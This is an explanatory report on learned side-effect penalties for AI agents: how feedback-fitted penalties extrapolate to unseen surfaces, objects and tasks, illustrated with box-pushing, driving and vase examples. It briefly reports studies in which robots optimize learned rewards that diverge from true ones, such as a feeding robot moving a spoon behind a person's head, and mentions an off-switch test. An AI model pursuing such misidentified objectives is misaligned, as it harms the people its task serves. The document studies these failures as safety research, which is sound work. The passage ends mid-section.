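# How learned side-effect penalties generalize to new objects, states and environments

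## What a learned side-effect penalty is and what can be new to it

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A side effect is a change that the agent causes in its surroundings and that its task did not call for. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on several ways of measuring side effects, defined the term in much the same way on the podcast AXRP (2021), as an impact that the agent's objective did not require. Some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome, but this report is mostly about those that people would object to.

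A learned side-effect penalty is a function that scores how bad an action's side effects are. Its designers fit it to human feedback or demonstrations instead of writing it by hand. People can judge only some of the situations an agent will meet, so the function has to generalize to the rest, where its scores may be wrong.

### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates most of the problem with a small example. A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its designers gave it everything it needs to plan a fast route, but they overlooked that the box could dirty a rug. The robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it, and its model includes no penalty for this.

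In the simulated version, the room is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Each of these variables is a *feature*, and the features together make up the *state representation*. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving to the next cell. A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state. Every action here takes one unit of time, which is subtracted from the reward, so the quickest plan has the highest total reward. The states, actions and rewards, together with a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model for this kind of planning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and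 action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state.

An agent learns and applies a penalty in three steps. It first collects feedback, for example by asking a person whether pushing a box on a certain surface is acceptable, or by watching a person do the task. It then fits a function that predicts the penalty for any state-action pair, including those the feedback did not cover. Finally, it plans again with the predicted penalties included.

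A designer can include side-effect penalties in more than one way. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and let the agent give up a limited amount of task reward, which they call slack, to reduce the penalty. Suppose the robot has two routes. The straight one takes 10 moves, four of them across the rug at a penalty of 5 each, and the detour takes 14. With a slack of four moves, the robot takes the detour; with a slack of three, it crosses the rug. The designer could instead multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. If each move reduces the reward by 1, the detour loses 4 points of reward and avoids 20 points of penalty, so the robot takes it once the weight exceeds one fifth. A *constraint* is stricter than either method because it forbids crossing the rug, however long the detour is.

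In this basic form, the planner treats every predicted penalty alike, whether it is based on a person's judgement or is only an estimate from the fitted function. This can lead to a *false allow*, where a harmful effect goes unpenalized. For example, if the function predicts zero penalty for a rug that people don't want driven over, the robot drives over it. It can also lead to a *false deny*, where a harmless effect is penalized, as when the function assigns a rubber mat the penalty for a rug and the robot takes a longer route to avoid it. False denies seem less serious, but they can persist because a robot that always avoids the mat never gives anyone occasion to say that driving over it is fine.

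The formal definitions help explain these errors. Saisubramanian and colleagues define the true penalty as depending on the agent's actions, the environment, and the user's tolerance, but the function their agent learns takes only a state and an action. If something about the room or its owner matters but isn't included in the state, the function implicitly holds it fixed at its value when the feedback was given.

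### Why anyone learns the penalty

The obvious alternative is to list the bad effects and penalize each one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this impractical, because a single action can have a great many effects. A better alternative is a general measure of impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the form that most such measures share:

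R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified, and b is a baseline, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state s deviates from that baseline, and λ sets how much the deviation counts.

Designers have defined d in different ways. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) penalizes the agent for any difference from the starting state, except in the variables that the agent is supposed to change. Turner and colleagues penalize it for changing its own ability to pursue other goals, which can be randomly generated. Both methods have an advantage over a learned penalty because they don't need anyone to say what they mind, and they can score a surface that no person has judged.

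The size of a change is a poor guide to whether people object to it. A measure that counts dirty floor cells treats mud on a rug the same as mud on a doormat, even though doormats are meant to catch mud. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose movements may alter the weather slightly, which nobody would mind, though people would care a good deal if it caused a hurricane. They argue that current measures still need some notion of the value of an impact, because impacts can be neutral or positive as well as negative.

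Feedback supplies that notion of value, but it doesn't apply as widely as a hand-written measure. The judgements address only some of the possible states and actions. Outside this *coverage*, the penalty depends on how the learned function extrapolates.

### The hope of transfer

The idea that a penalty might carry over from one task to another goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper suggested learning an "impact regularizer" (a term that discourages impact) by training over many tasks, instead of defining it by hand, because side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory control robot should probably avoid knocking over very similar objects.

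The paper proposed training the side-effect part and the task part with separate parameters, so that a designer could keep one and replace the other. It also suggested that a regularizer known to produce safe behaviour on one task might be easier to establish as safe on the next. The first test it suggested was a toy world with a fixed goal and a new random layout of obstacles in every episode. The eventual aim was "successful transfer to totally new applications".

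This proposal assumes that people mind much the same things whatever job the robot is doing, and that the learned function can recognize those things in a new setting. The first assumption can be true without the second. People may dislike dirty rugs in every house, but a function trained in one house may still fail to recognize the rug in another.

The claim about people also has exceptions. Amodei and colleagues note in the same paper that harsh cleaning materials that work well on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office. The agent's action is the same in both places, so whether anyone objects depends only on the place. Later researchers still took up the proposal. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, for example, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate safety agent on one task and reused it on others.

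### Four ways a situation can be new

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of situations in training and p* for the one in use, and they assume plenty of labels for p₀ and few or none for p*. They want a system under shift to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because a system can be confident when it is wrong, and then nobody is alerted to the error.

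Household robots have already encountered such shifts. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked into the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

Researchers have classified novelty in several ways. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, sorts situations by what changed in the world, using a hierarchy of eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. For a learned penalty, it is more useful to classify a change by how it affects the function's inputs and whether it changes the correct penalty. There are then four cases to distinguish.

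The mildest kind of novelty is usually *a new arrangement of known things*, such as a rug moved to the window or a box that starts in another corner. Saisubramanian and colleagues fit their penalty to two state features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, and leave out its coordinates. The predicted penalty for pushing the box across the rug therefore stays the same when the rug moves. If they had included the coordinates, the function could have learned to penalize a corner of the room. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when inputs appear in new proportions but the right answer for each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues warn that assuming the right answers stay the same is a very strong and untestable assumption.

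*A new kind of object* can also make the predicted penalty unreliable. Suppose people judged pushes over the rug and over bare boards, and the robot now comes to a sheepskin. If the surface feature is just a code number, the sheepskin gets a number that never occurred in training, and the predicted penalty depends mostly on the fitting method. If the features record how soft a surface is and how hard it is to wash, the sheepskin is close to the rug, so the judgments about the rug give some reason to trust the prediction, though it could still be wrong.

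With *a new task or new dynamics*, the old answer may be wrong even when every object in the room is familiar. If the box is put on clean wheels, it no longer dirties the rug, but the features are still "pushing" and "rug", so the function gives a false deny. If the box is filled with leaking paint tins, it ruins the bare boards that people had approved, and the function gives a false allow. A new task can also change the right answer. If the robot's new job is to take the rug away for washing, a little more dirt hardly matters. *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment for agents that meet novelty, separates changes in objects from changes in what actions do, and leaves changes of goal to research on multiple tasks. For a penalty that someone hopes to reuse, changes of goal and changes of dynamics belong together, since either can alter the right answer while the inputs look the same.

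In the remaining case, the agent has no feature for what is new. A designer might well leave the surface type out of the state, since the robot does not need it to push a box quickly. The rug and the boards would then look identical to the robot. People would object to a push on one surface and accept it on the other, but the robot's state would describe both pushes the same way, so the function could at best average the two judgments. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) calls such a change imperceptible, meaning that the world is new but the observation is not, so the agent cannot react to the change directly. A check for unfamiliar inputs could catch an unknown code number for a sheepskin, but not a difference that the state leaves out.

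Novelty does not always lead to error. Boult and colleagues also define "managed" novelty, which barely reduces the agent's performance, and a rug in a new colour would normally be an example. But even just rearranging objects can produce a *novel effect*, a kind of change that never came up while the agent was learning the penalty. For example, a rug that someone has moved under a floor lamp may catch on the box and bring the lamp down.

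### Uncertainty that more evidence could remove

An agent that could identify which of its predictions were guesses could treat them more cautiously. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of evidence, and more or better evidence could remove it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the process itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. For example, if a box sheds dirt on one push in five and nothing measurable predicts which, more feedback won't let the agent predict whether the next push will leave a mark.

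Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent measures. *JUCAL* notes that an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. For example, if a robot's features don't include the floor surface, complaints about its pushing appear random. Adding a floor sensor removes much of that apparent randomness.

Whether more evidence reduces uncertainty depends on where the evidence comes from. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as whatever further data will reduce, usually meaning data from the same source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to prove that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. In the example, all the training data comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden bit determines the label. Data from the first region reveals nothing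 about that bit, so the uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however much of that data is collected, but one observation from the second region removes it entirely.

In the robot's room, the bare boards are the region with data and the sheepskin is the region without. The agent may be as uncertain about the sheepskin after ten thousand judgements about the boards as it was before, though a single judgement about the sheepskin would settle the matter. Young's construction is an extreme case because it deliberately removes every link between the two regions. Boards and sheepskins are both things that people walk on and have to clean, and how much the agent can learn about one from a judgement about the other depends on which of those shared properties it has as features.

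## How feedback on some states becomes a penalty for all states

The penalty a fitted function assigns to the sheepskin depends on which labels the agent collected and on how the fitting method estimates penalties for unlabeled states. Saisubramanian and colleagues studied both in their 2022 paper on the box and the rug, which compared eight ways of collecting labels.

### A second reward function

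Their agent keeps its original reward for the task and adds a second reward function that holds only the side-effect penalties. They kept the two separate because time spent pushing and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units, and someone would have to tune an exchange rate to add them. Separation also prevents a mistake in the learned penalty from corrupting the part of the model that already does the task well.

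The slack, written δ, limits how much task reward the planner may give up to lower the penalty. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the method solves the problem with and without the harmful actions and takes the difference between the two results. The route over the rug takes 10 moves and the detour takes 14, so the slack is 4. If no plan remains without the harmful actions, the method returns an infinite slack and the user has to choose a value. The calculation requires knowing which actions are harmful, so an agent that uses its learned penalty to identify them could also get the slack wrong.

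Because the task comes first, the robot still causes any side effect it can't avoid within the slack. In their 2021 overview of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues say this makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical harms.

There is also a catch in how the planner spends the slack. At each state it allows an action *a* only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where Q is the expected task reward after taking an action, the maximum runs over all available actions a′, and γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 4, the robot may give up only 0.2 at any one state, which can rule out a detour whose cost falls on a single turn. In 2023, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, demonstrated the problem on a strip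 of four cells. The robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5, and the slack was exactly 5. The 2022 planner never wrapped the box, even with a perfect penalty function. On a 15 by 15 grid with a slack of 25 percent, again with perfect penalties, it still dirtied the rug in about 97 percent of runs.

A robot that dirties the rug may therefore have a good penalty function but a planner that can't act on it. This matters when interpreting the experiments, because most of them measure the penalty the robot incurs after planning, not the accuracy of the penalty function.

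### What each kind of feedback leaves unlabelled

With random queries, the agent picks state-action pairs at random and a person gives the exact penalty for each. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case, since people can rarely give an exact penalty for an isolated action. With approval feedback, the person only accepts or rejects the action. A strict judge rejects every action that has a side effect, and a lenient judge rejects only those with severe ones. Every rejected action gets the same penalty, which was 10 in the experiments, the highest in the problem.

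To give corrections, a person watches the robot carry out its usual plan. If the person objects to an action, they stop the robot and name an acceptable alternative. The robot then assigns a penalty of 10 to every action in that state except the named one, and 0 to the actions the person didn't interrupt.

When feedback comes from demonstrations, a person does the whole task. In each state the person passed through, the agent compares the person's action with the one it would have taken under its own plan. The agent's action gets a penalty of 10 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The agent uses the demonstration only for this comparison and doesn't imitate it.

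The robot can also explore without a person, preferably in a simulator. It takes a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, otherwise follows its plan, and receives the penalty for what it did.

| Feedback | Errors in the labels | What stays unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | None, if the person gets the number right | Pairs the agent did not happen to draw |
| Strict approval | Mild effects get 10 | Pairs the agent did not happen to draw |
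| Lenient approval | Mild effects get 0 | Pairs the agent did not happen to draw |
| Corrections | Harmless alternatives get 10 | States off the robot's route, and untried actions wherever nobody stepped in |
| Demonstrations | Harmless actions get 10 if the person did something else | States the person did not visit, and all actions outside the robot's plan |
| Exploration | None, if the designer set the simulator's penalties correctly | States far from the robot's usual route |

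Labeling errors from corrections can spread to other pushes. Suppose the robot stands on bare boards, about to push the box east onto the rug, and the person tells it to go north. The rule also marks south and west as bad, although going either way would keep the box on boards. Elsewhere in the same run, the robot pushed the box over boards and the person didn't object, so those pushes were labeled 0. A function fitted by squared error predicts the average label for pushes it can't tell apart, so if one board push in ten is labeled 10, every board push gets a penalty of 1. The planner will still prefer boards to a rug with a penalty of 10, so a few such errors have little effect, but they add up if the person has to step in often.

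*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) later added more feedback formats, including a ranking query, in which a person picks the safer of two actions. The agent marks the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the choice is random, so exactly one label is wrong.

Anand and Saisubramanian also treat missing labels differently from the 2022 paper, which fits the function only to the feedback the agent gathered. They first label every state-action pair safe, then overwrite those labels where there is feedback, so pairs without feedback enter the training data as harmless.

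### The box-pushing and driving tests

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the 2022 framework on two simulated problems, each with five instances on a 15 by 15 grid. In box-pushing, one surface type carries a penalty of 10, another a penalty of 5, and a third is harmless. In driving, each fast move adds 1 to the total the car tries to minimize, and each slow move adds 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. The agent could make up to 7,000 queries, and the results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution.

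The agent extends the labels to other states by fitting a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. The researchers chose the forest's settings by three-fold cross-validation: they fitted it on two thirds of the labels, measured the error on the remaining third, and repeated this until each third had been held out once. Because the held-out labels come from the same feedback as the rest, this procedure can select settings that predict well for the states the feedback covers but extrapolate badly to others.

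When the agent could avoid all side effects, corrections reduced the penalty with few samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced it by 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild effects. Raising the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the computed value tended to lower the penalty further, with only a small increase in task cost.

Demonstrations worked better than no feedback, but they did not always reduce the penalty, even with a larger budget. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that the agent gets too few examples of bad actions and no information about states outside the demonstrations, and that it can't distinguish mild effects from severe ones. Sometimes the slack is also too small for the robot to follow the demonstrated route. The lack of bad examples seems hard to fix with more demonstrations of the same kind. If a person always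 walks around the rug, they never visit a state on it, so more such demonstrations would leave those states unlabelled.

This may partly explain why demonstrations caught up with the other methods in box-pushing rooms where every route crossed a bad surface, since the demonstrator had to cross one too. Strict approval became less effective in those rooms because it had assigned a penalty of 10 to both mild and severe surfaces, so the agent couldn't pick the less harmful one.

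Demonstrations were still less effective than corrections when Anand and Saisubramanian removed most of the coverage gap by having the person demonstrate a safe action in states that the agent selected. Combining demonstrations with another format made them much more useful, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task about not breaking vases. Software simulated the person for most of these formats, so it is unclear how well the comparison holds for real people, who make mistakes and lose patience.

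Performance also depended on the planner. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted a method that reduces the task reward by a weighted measure of deviation. With penalties learned from random queries, it did poorly at every query budget, but with perfect penalties it sometimes came close to an agent with complete knowledge.

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, reran the 2022 framework with strict approval on both problems. The average penalty per run was 0.76 in box-pushing, where a single mild effect carries a penalty of 5, but 8.24 in driving, equivalent to nearly one severe splash per trip. Their own method averaged 0.30 in box-pushing and 2.97 in driving. The driving results varied widely, with standard deviations of 8.75 for the 2022 framework and 6.61 for their method.

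Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped where the driving agent's labels came from. Random sampling covered the grid most widely, while exploration stayed in a narrow band around the original route. Exploration still did about as well as random queries in the box-pushing rooms with unavoidable side effects. The researchers' explanation is that the states near the route are often the ones that matter for the task.

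The small number of features probably helped too. In box-pushing, the forest has two features and there are three surfaces, so only six inputs are possible in a room of 225 cells. A label on one rug cell therefore informs the prediction for every rug cell in the room. Driving has at most eight possible inputs, from speed, puddle and pedestrian. Anand and Saisubramanian list three, three and four possible combinations for three of their own test problems.

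The five instances of each problem changed the starting positions and moved the harmful areas but used the same kinds of surface, so the forest received no new inputs. The tests are good evidence that an agent can recover a very short table of penalties from incomplete and partly wrong labels, provided the table includes the right features (results got worse without the surface type). They don't show what the forest would predict for a new kind of surface.

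### A surface nobody labelled

We can work out what a regression tree would do because its fitting rule is simple. The tree divides the data with a yes-or-no test, divides each part again, and predicts the average label in each final group. At every step it picks the test that leaves the smallest squared error. The 2022 experiments used the scikit-learn library, whose trees don't support categorical variables, according to its *Decision Trees* page, so a designer has to turn "rug" and "boards" into numbers first.

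Suppose the designer uses code 0 for boards, 1 for a white rug and 2 for a doormat, and each has one label, with penalties of 0, 10 and 5. The tree can split first at 0.5 or at 1.5. Splitting at 0.5 groups the rug with the doormat. Their average penalty is 7.5, so the squared error is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. Splitting at 1.5 groups the boards with the rug, and the squared error is 5² + 5² = 50. The tree therefore splits at 0.5 first, then separates the rug from the doormat at 1.5.

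Now the robot comes to a sheepskin, which gets the next free number, 3. Since 3 is above both thresholds, the tree returns 5, the penalty for a doormat, as it would for any higher code. The sheepskin gets the penalty of whichever known surface came last on the designer's list. If the boards had come last, its penalty would have been 0. In the 2022 box-pushing problem, the surface with the highest number, 3, is harmless, so if the agent received those codes as plain numbers, a fourth surface would have counted as harmless too. With plenty of labels for each surface, practically every tree in the forest would agree, so the vote would not show that the code was new.

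The usual remedy is to give each known surface its own indicator, which is 1 on that surface and 0 elsewhere. This removes the meaningless order, but the sheepskin now has a 0 in all three places, and the answer depends on which indicators the tree happens to test. Splitting first on boards or first on the rug leaves an error of 12.5 either way, and the second split is a tie as well:

| First test | Second test | Penalty for the sheepskin |
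|---|---|---|
| Boards? | Rug? | 5 |
| Boards? | Doormat? | 10 |
| Rug? | Boards? | 5 |
| Rug? | Doormat? | 0 |

Unequal numbers of labels break the first tie. With 50 labels for boards and 40 for each of the others, testing for boards leaves an error of 500 and testing for the rug leaves about 556, so the tree tests for boards first and the sheepskin gets a penalty of 5 or 10. With 50 labels for the rug and 40 for each of the others, the tree tests for the rug first and the sheepskin gets 0 or 5. The number of comments people made about rugs and boards would therefore help determine whether the robot may drive over a sheepskin.

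Some software splits directly on categories, which avoids numbering them but still requires a rule for categories that were not seen in training. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) calls this the "absent levels" problem and argues that overlooking it can systematically bias a model. For squared error, such a tree sorts the categories by their average label and sends those with lower averages left and those with higher averages right. A program that always sends unknown categories right will therefore tend to predict high penalties for them, and one that always sends them left will tend to predict low penalties.

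Au also points out that a category that appears in the data can still be absent from one tree's resample, or from one branch because earlier splits removed it. If people judged the robot crossing a marble floor empty-handed but never pushing the box across one, marble is missing from the "pushing" branch, where the type of floor matters most.

A designer could also record the unknown surface as a missing value. If the training data had no missing values for that feature, scikit-learn sends the case to whichever side of the split has more samples, so the predicted penalty again depends on the number of labels. With any of these encodings, a tree can't predict a penalty higher than the highest one it was trained on, even for a surface far more delicate than the rug, because each prediction is an average of training labels.

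A tree may often be right about the sheepskin, and 5 might be quite a sensible guess. But nobody chose that value. It came from the encoding, which determines the default for unknown surfaces unless the designer sets one.

### Side effects that build up over a sequence

In the 2022 framework, the penalty for a route has to be the sum of the penalties for its steps. Some side effects can't be represented accurately that way. A passenger may not mind if the car drives fast through one puddle but may object if it drives fast through puddles for a quarter of the trip. A designer could add a counter to the state, but that makes planning harder, and the designer would have to know in advance what to count.

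Srivastava and colleagues use a *finite-state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of internal nodes. At each step, a labelling function converts the state and action into a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the car is going fast and whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby. The controller then moves to another node, with a probability that depends on the current node and those facts, so the node summarizes the trip so far. When the car reaches its goal, the controller classifies the trip as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

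Training learns these probabilities from whole trips, each labeled only with a final category. It uses expectation-maximization, which infers which nodes the controller passed through, updates the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeats until the improvement is small.

In the box-pushing test, the effect was mild if the robot had dirtied up to 25 percent of the rug by the end and severe above that. The researchers trained on 75 trajectories and tested on 305 others. Accuracy was 67 percent with four nodes and 91 percent with eight. In the driving test, they trained on 300 trajectories and tested on 1,155. Accuracy was 67 percent with four nodes and 93 percent with eight.

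These figures are probably a little optimistic. Srivastava's longer account, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (2023), reports that the researchers ran the training procedure ten times from random starting points and kept the version with the best accuracy on the test set. They also used the test results to choose the number of nodes. Larger controllers weren't always better. In the driving task, planning results were worse with nine nodes, which Srivastava attributes to overfitting.

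The planning results are more persuasive because they test the predictions on behaviour that was rare or absent in the training data. The training trajectories came from the robot's original policy with some random actions mixed in, whereas a robot that avoids side effects has to behave differently. Srivastava and colleagues planned with the learned controllers and simulated each new policy 10,000 times. In box-pushing, the planner found no solution with a slack of 15 percent, but no run had a side effect at 20 or 25 percent. In driving, no run had a side effect at any of the three settings.

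Much of this success depends on the labelling function, which the designers supplied. The controller can handle a puddle in a new place because the function already classifies it as a puddle. If the car came to a patch of wet cement, the controller would have no fact to represent it.

Low and colleagues don't use the labelling function. They train a recurrent neural network on the raw states and actions. This kind of network processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. One of their tests involves heating a building. Unknown to the designer, one room holds servers and should stay below 21°C. A single step above the limit is harmless, two or three in a row are a mild side effect, and four or more are severe. In the other test, an agent crosses an area with a dirty zone, and the severity depends on how many steps it spends there.

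The network classified about 99 percent of trajectories correctly in both tests, but it needed close to 200,000 labelled trajectories for each, more than most people would label. Srivastava and colleagues used 300 for driving. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the hand-made facts probably account for much of the difference.

With the learned classifier, the agent almost always met its target of avoiding side effects in 95 percent of crossings. But the dirty zone was a fixed rectangle and the network received the agent's position, so the data fit both "stay out of the dirt" and "stay out of that rectangle". If someone cleaned the zone and spilled dirt elsewhere, the classifier would most likely keep penalizing the agent for entering the clean rectangle.

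## Spurious features and the wrong level of description

Low and colleagues' classifier could have learned to avoid either the dirt or the rectangle, because the dirt was always inside the rectangle. The same ambiguity arises whenever two features always occur together in the feedback and people object to only one of them. The other is a *spurious feature*, and a penalty that relies on it can match every label and still be wrong for a new object.

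### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a household robot has to learn which objects it may knock over. People objected when it knocked over a blue porcelain vase and a blue glass bowl, at a penalty of 10 each, and didn't mind about a red cushion or a wooden crate. The robot's features record whether an object is blue and whether it is fragile, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let the penalty be a weighted sum:

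penalty = w_blue · blue + w_fragile · fragile

The cushion and the crate have zeros for both features, so they fit any weights. The vase and the bowl have ones for both, so they only require the weights to add up to 10. Weights of 10 and 0 ("avoid blue"), weights of 0 and 10 ("avoid fragile"), and any mixture of the two all fit perfectly.

The predicted penalty for breaking a clear glass vase is w_fragile, which could be anything from 0 to 10 if neither weight is negative. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, a common fitting method that adjusts them in small steps, would raise each to 5. The robot would then treat breaking the clear vase as half as bad as breaking a blue one.

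One label for an object with just one of the two features is enough to determine both weights, whereas more labels for blue vases and red cushions would only repeat the same equation. If someone objects to breaking the clear vase, w_fragile has to be 10 and w_blue 0. The same follows if nobody minds about a blue cushion, because w_blue then has to be 0 and the complaints about the vase and the bowl must be due to fragility.

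A random forest needs a few more labels. With the original labels, each tree can split on colour or fragility equally well. If half the trees choose each, the forest predicts 5 for the clear vase. Adding one blue cushion breaks the tie only in trees whose resample includes it. About 37 percent of resamples leave it out, and half of those trees still split on colour, so the prediction rises to about 8.2. With three blue cushions, it would be about 9.8.

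Real objects have more than two features, and several may coincide with fragility. For example, every blue object may also have stood on a shelf. An objection to breaking a clear vase on the floor would then rule out both colour and shelf, while an unbroken blue cushion on the floor would rule out only colour.

### Experiments on causal confusion

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learned function relies on something that merely accompanies the cause. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. A simulated judge picked the better of two recorded movements according to a known true reward. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the researchers then trained a robot to maximize it. These were rewards for whole tasks, not separate side-effect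 penalties, but the fitting problem is the same.

With 52,326 comparisons per task, the learned rewards predicted the judge's choices on unseen pairs very well. The robots did much worse than robots trained on the true reward:

| Task | Correct predictions on unseen pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
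| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also gave higher scores to these failing robots than to the robots trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots can't explain the result.

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. On those recordings, the signed difference in position predicts the choices about as well as the distance does. The network learned the signed difference, so its reward kept increasing after the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

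More comparisons of the same kind had mixed effects. When Tien and colleagues increased the number from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6 to 60 percent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent in reaching and from 0 to 1 percent in scratching. In a simpler task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on a simulated animal's forward speed, more data made the learned reward roughly match the true one.

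Performance also stayed poor after 50 rounds of adding comparisons that involved the robot's latest behaviour, although these should supply the missing counterexamples. One possible reason is that the feeding task has 40 inputs, so correcting one spurious link may leave others in place.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a test much closer to the blue vase. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. For picking up a cube, the accuracy of a reward learned from comparisons fell from 98 percent of pairs before the swap to 54 percent after it when the network received size and colour as separate numbers, and from 83 to 17 percent when it received camera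 images. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the image-based reward must have been following colour most of the time.

More of the same data helped only a little here, too. The researchers trained on picking and placing together, with the larger cube red in one task and blue in the other. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy after the swap from 57 to 69 percent for picking and from 67 to 77 percent for placing.

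### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A learned penalty can also track roughly the right thing at the wrong level of description. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and someone complains. The complaint fits "don't touch this vase", "don't knock over vases", "don't knock over fragile things" and "never move anything". More complaints can eliminate the narrow rules, as when a complaint about a bowl shows that a rule about vases isn't enough. But no complaint can eliminate "never move anything", because that rule already forbids everything people complained about. Only evidence that some movement was harmless can do that, so an agent that learns solely from complaints may end up with a rule that is far too broad.

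*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) had language models write such rules themselves. The model receives a description of a small grid world and plans a route. For each step, it gets a single bit that marks the step as dangerous or not. After three attempts, it writes a short list of rules in plain English, which becomes part of its instructions for the next round. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns has to be in the rules.

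In the side-effects test, a box stands directly south of the agent, on the way to the goal. Pushing it south lodges it permanently in a corner and costs 10 points on a hidden safety score. The agent can instead walk around and push the box east, which takes two more steps but leaves the box where the agent could push it back. The language model concluded that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". With the danger signal, the median hidden score was 43, the score of the safe route, for both language models Gallego tried. Without the signal, the median was 35.

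The rule is correct for this room, but people would object to the box getting stuck, whatever direction the agent came from. If we swap the room's rows and columns, the corner is east of the box. Pushing from the west now traps the box and pushing from the north is harmless, so the rule wrongly allows the first push and wrongly forbids the second. Gallego tested the rules in the same room where the model had learned them and reports no test on a new layout. The study also includes five text scenarios, such as migrating a database, but the models learned new rules from scratch for those.

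The wording changed over the three rounds. The first version included the fact that coming from the north pushes the box into a dangerous position, which is close to the real reason. The second dropped this and kept the directions. The third generalized to approaching any hazardous cell from a safe direction, but gave no way to work out which direction is safe in another room.

Other rules in the study were narrower still. In a test about not disabling an off switch, the second round's rules included a list of eight moves to repeat, which would be useless in any other room. In the box room, the hidden score dropped to 35 when at least 10 percent of harmless steps triggered a false warning. The direct, unsafe route earns the same score, though Gallego describes the result as a partially safe policy.

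Language models also write rules that are too narrow or too general when they work from descriptions. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents caused by AI agents, used GPT-5 to write safety rules. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects, while a warning that microwaves may cause fires was so general that it raised false alarms.

One response is to keep the rules general and learn separately when each applies. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores safety rules as text and trains a small model to select the ones relevant to a task and scene. For example, a rule about liquids near electronics might apply only when there is a laptop on the table. People annotate which rules apply in the training scenes, so the training data also includes rules that don't apply. But the selection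 model can also learn a spurious feature. If every laptop in the annotated scenes stood on a desk, the model might select the liquids rule for any scene with a desk.

### When the agent's concepts change

Even a rule at the right level can stop working if the agent starts to describe the world differently. Suppose a robot represents a tiled floor as one object, either intact or broken up. People penalize the robot for breaking up the floor but label taking loose tiles out of a box as harmless.

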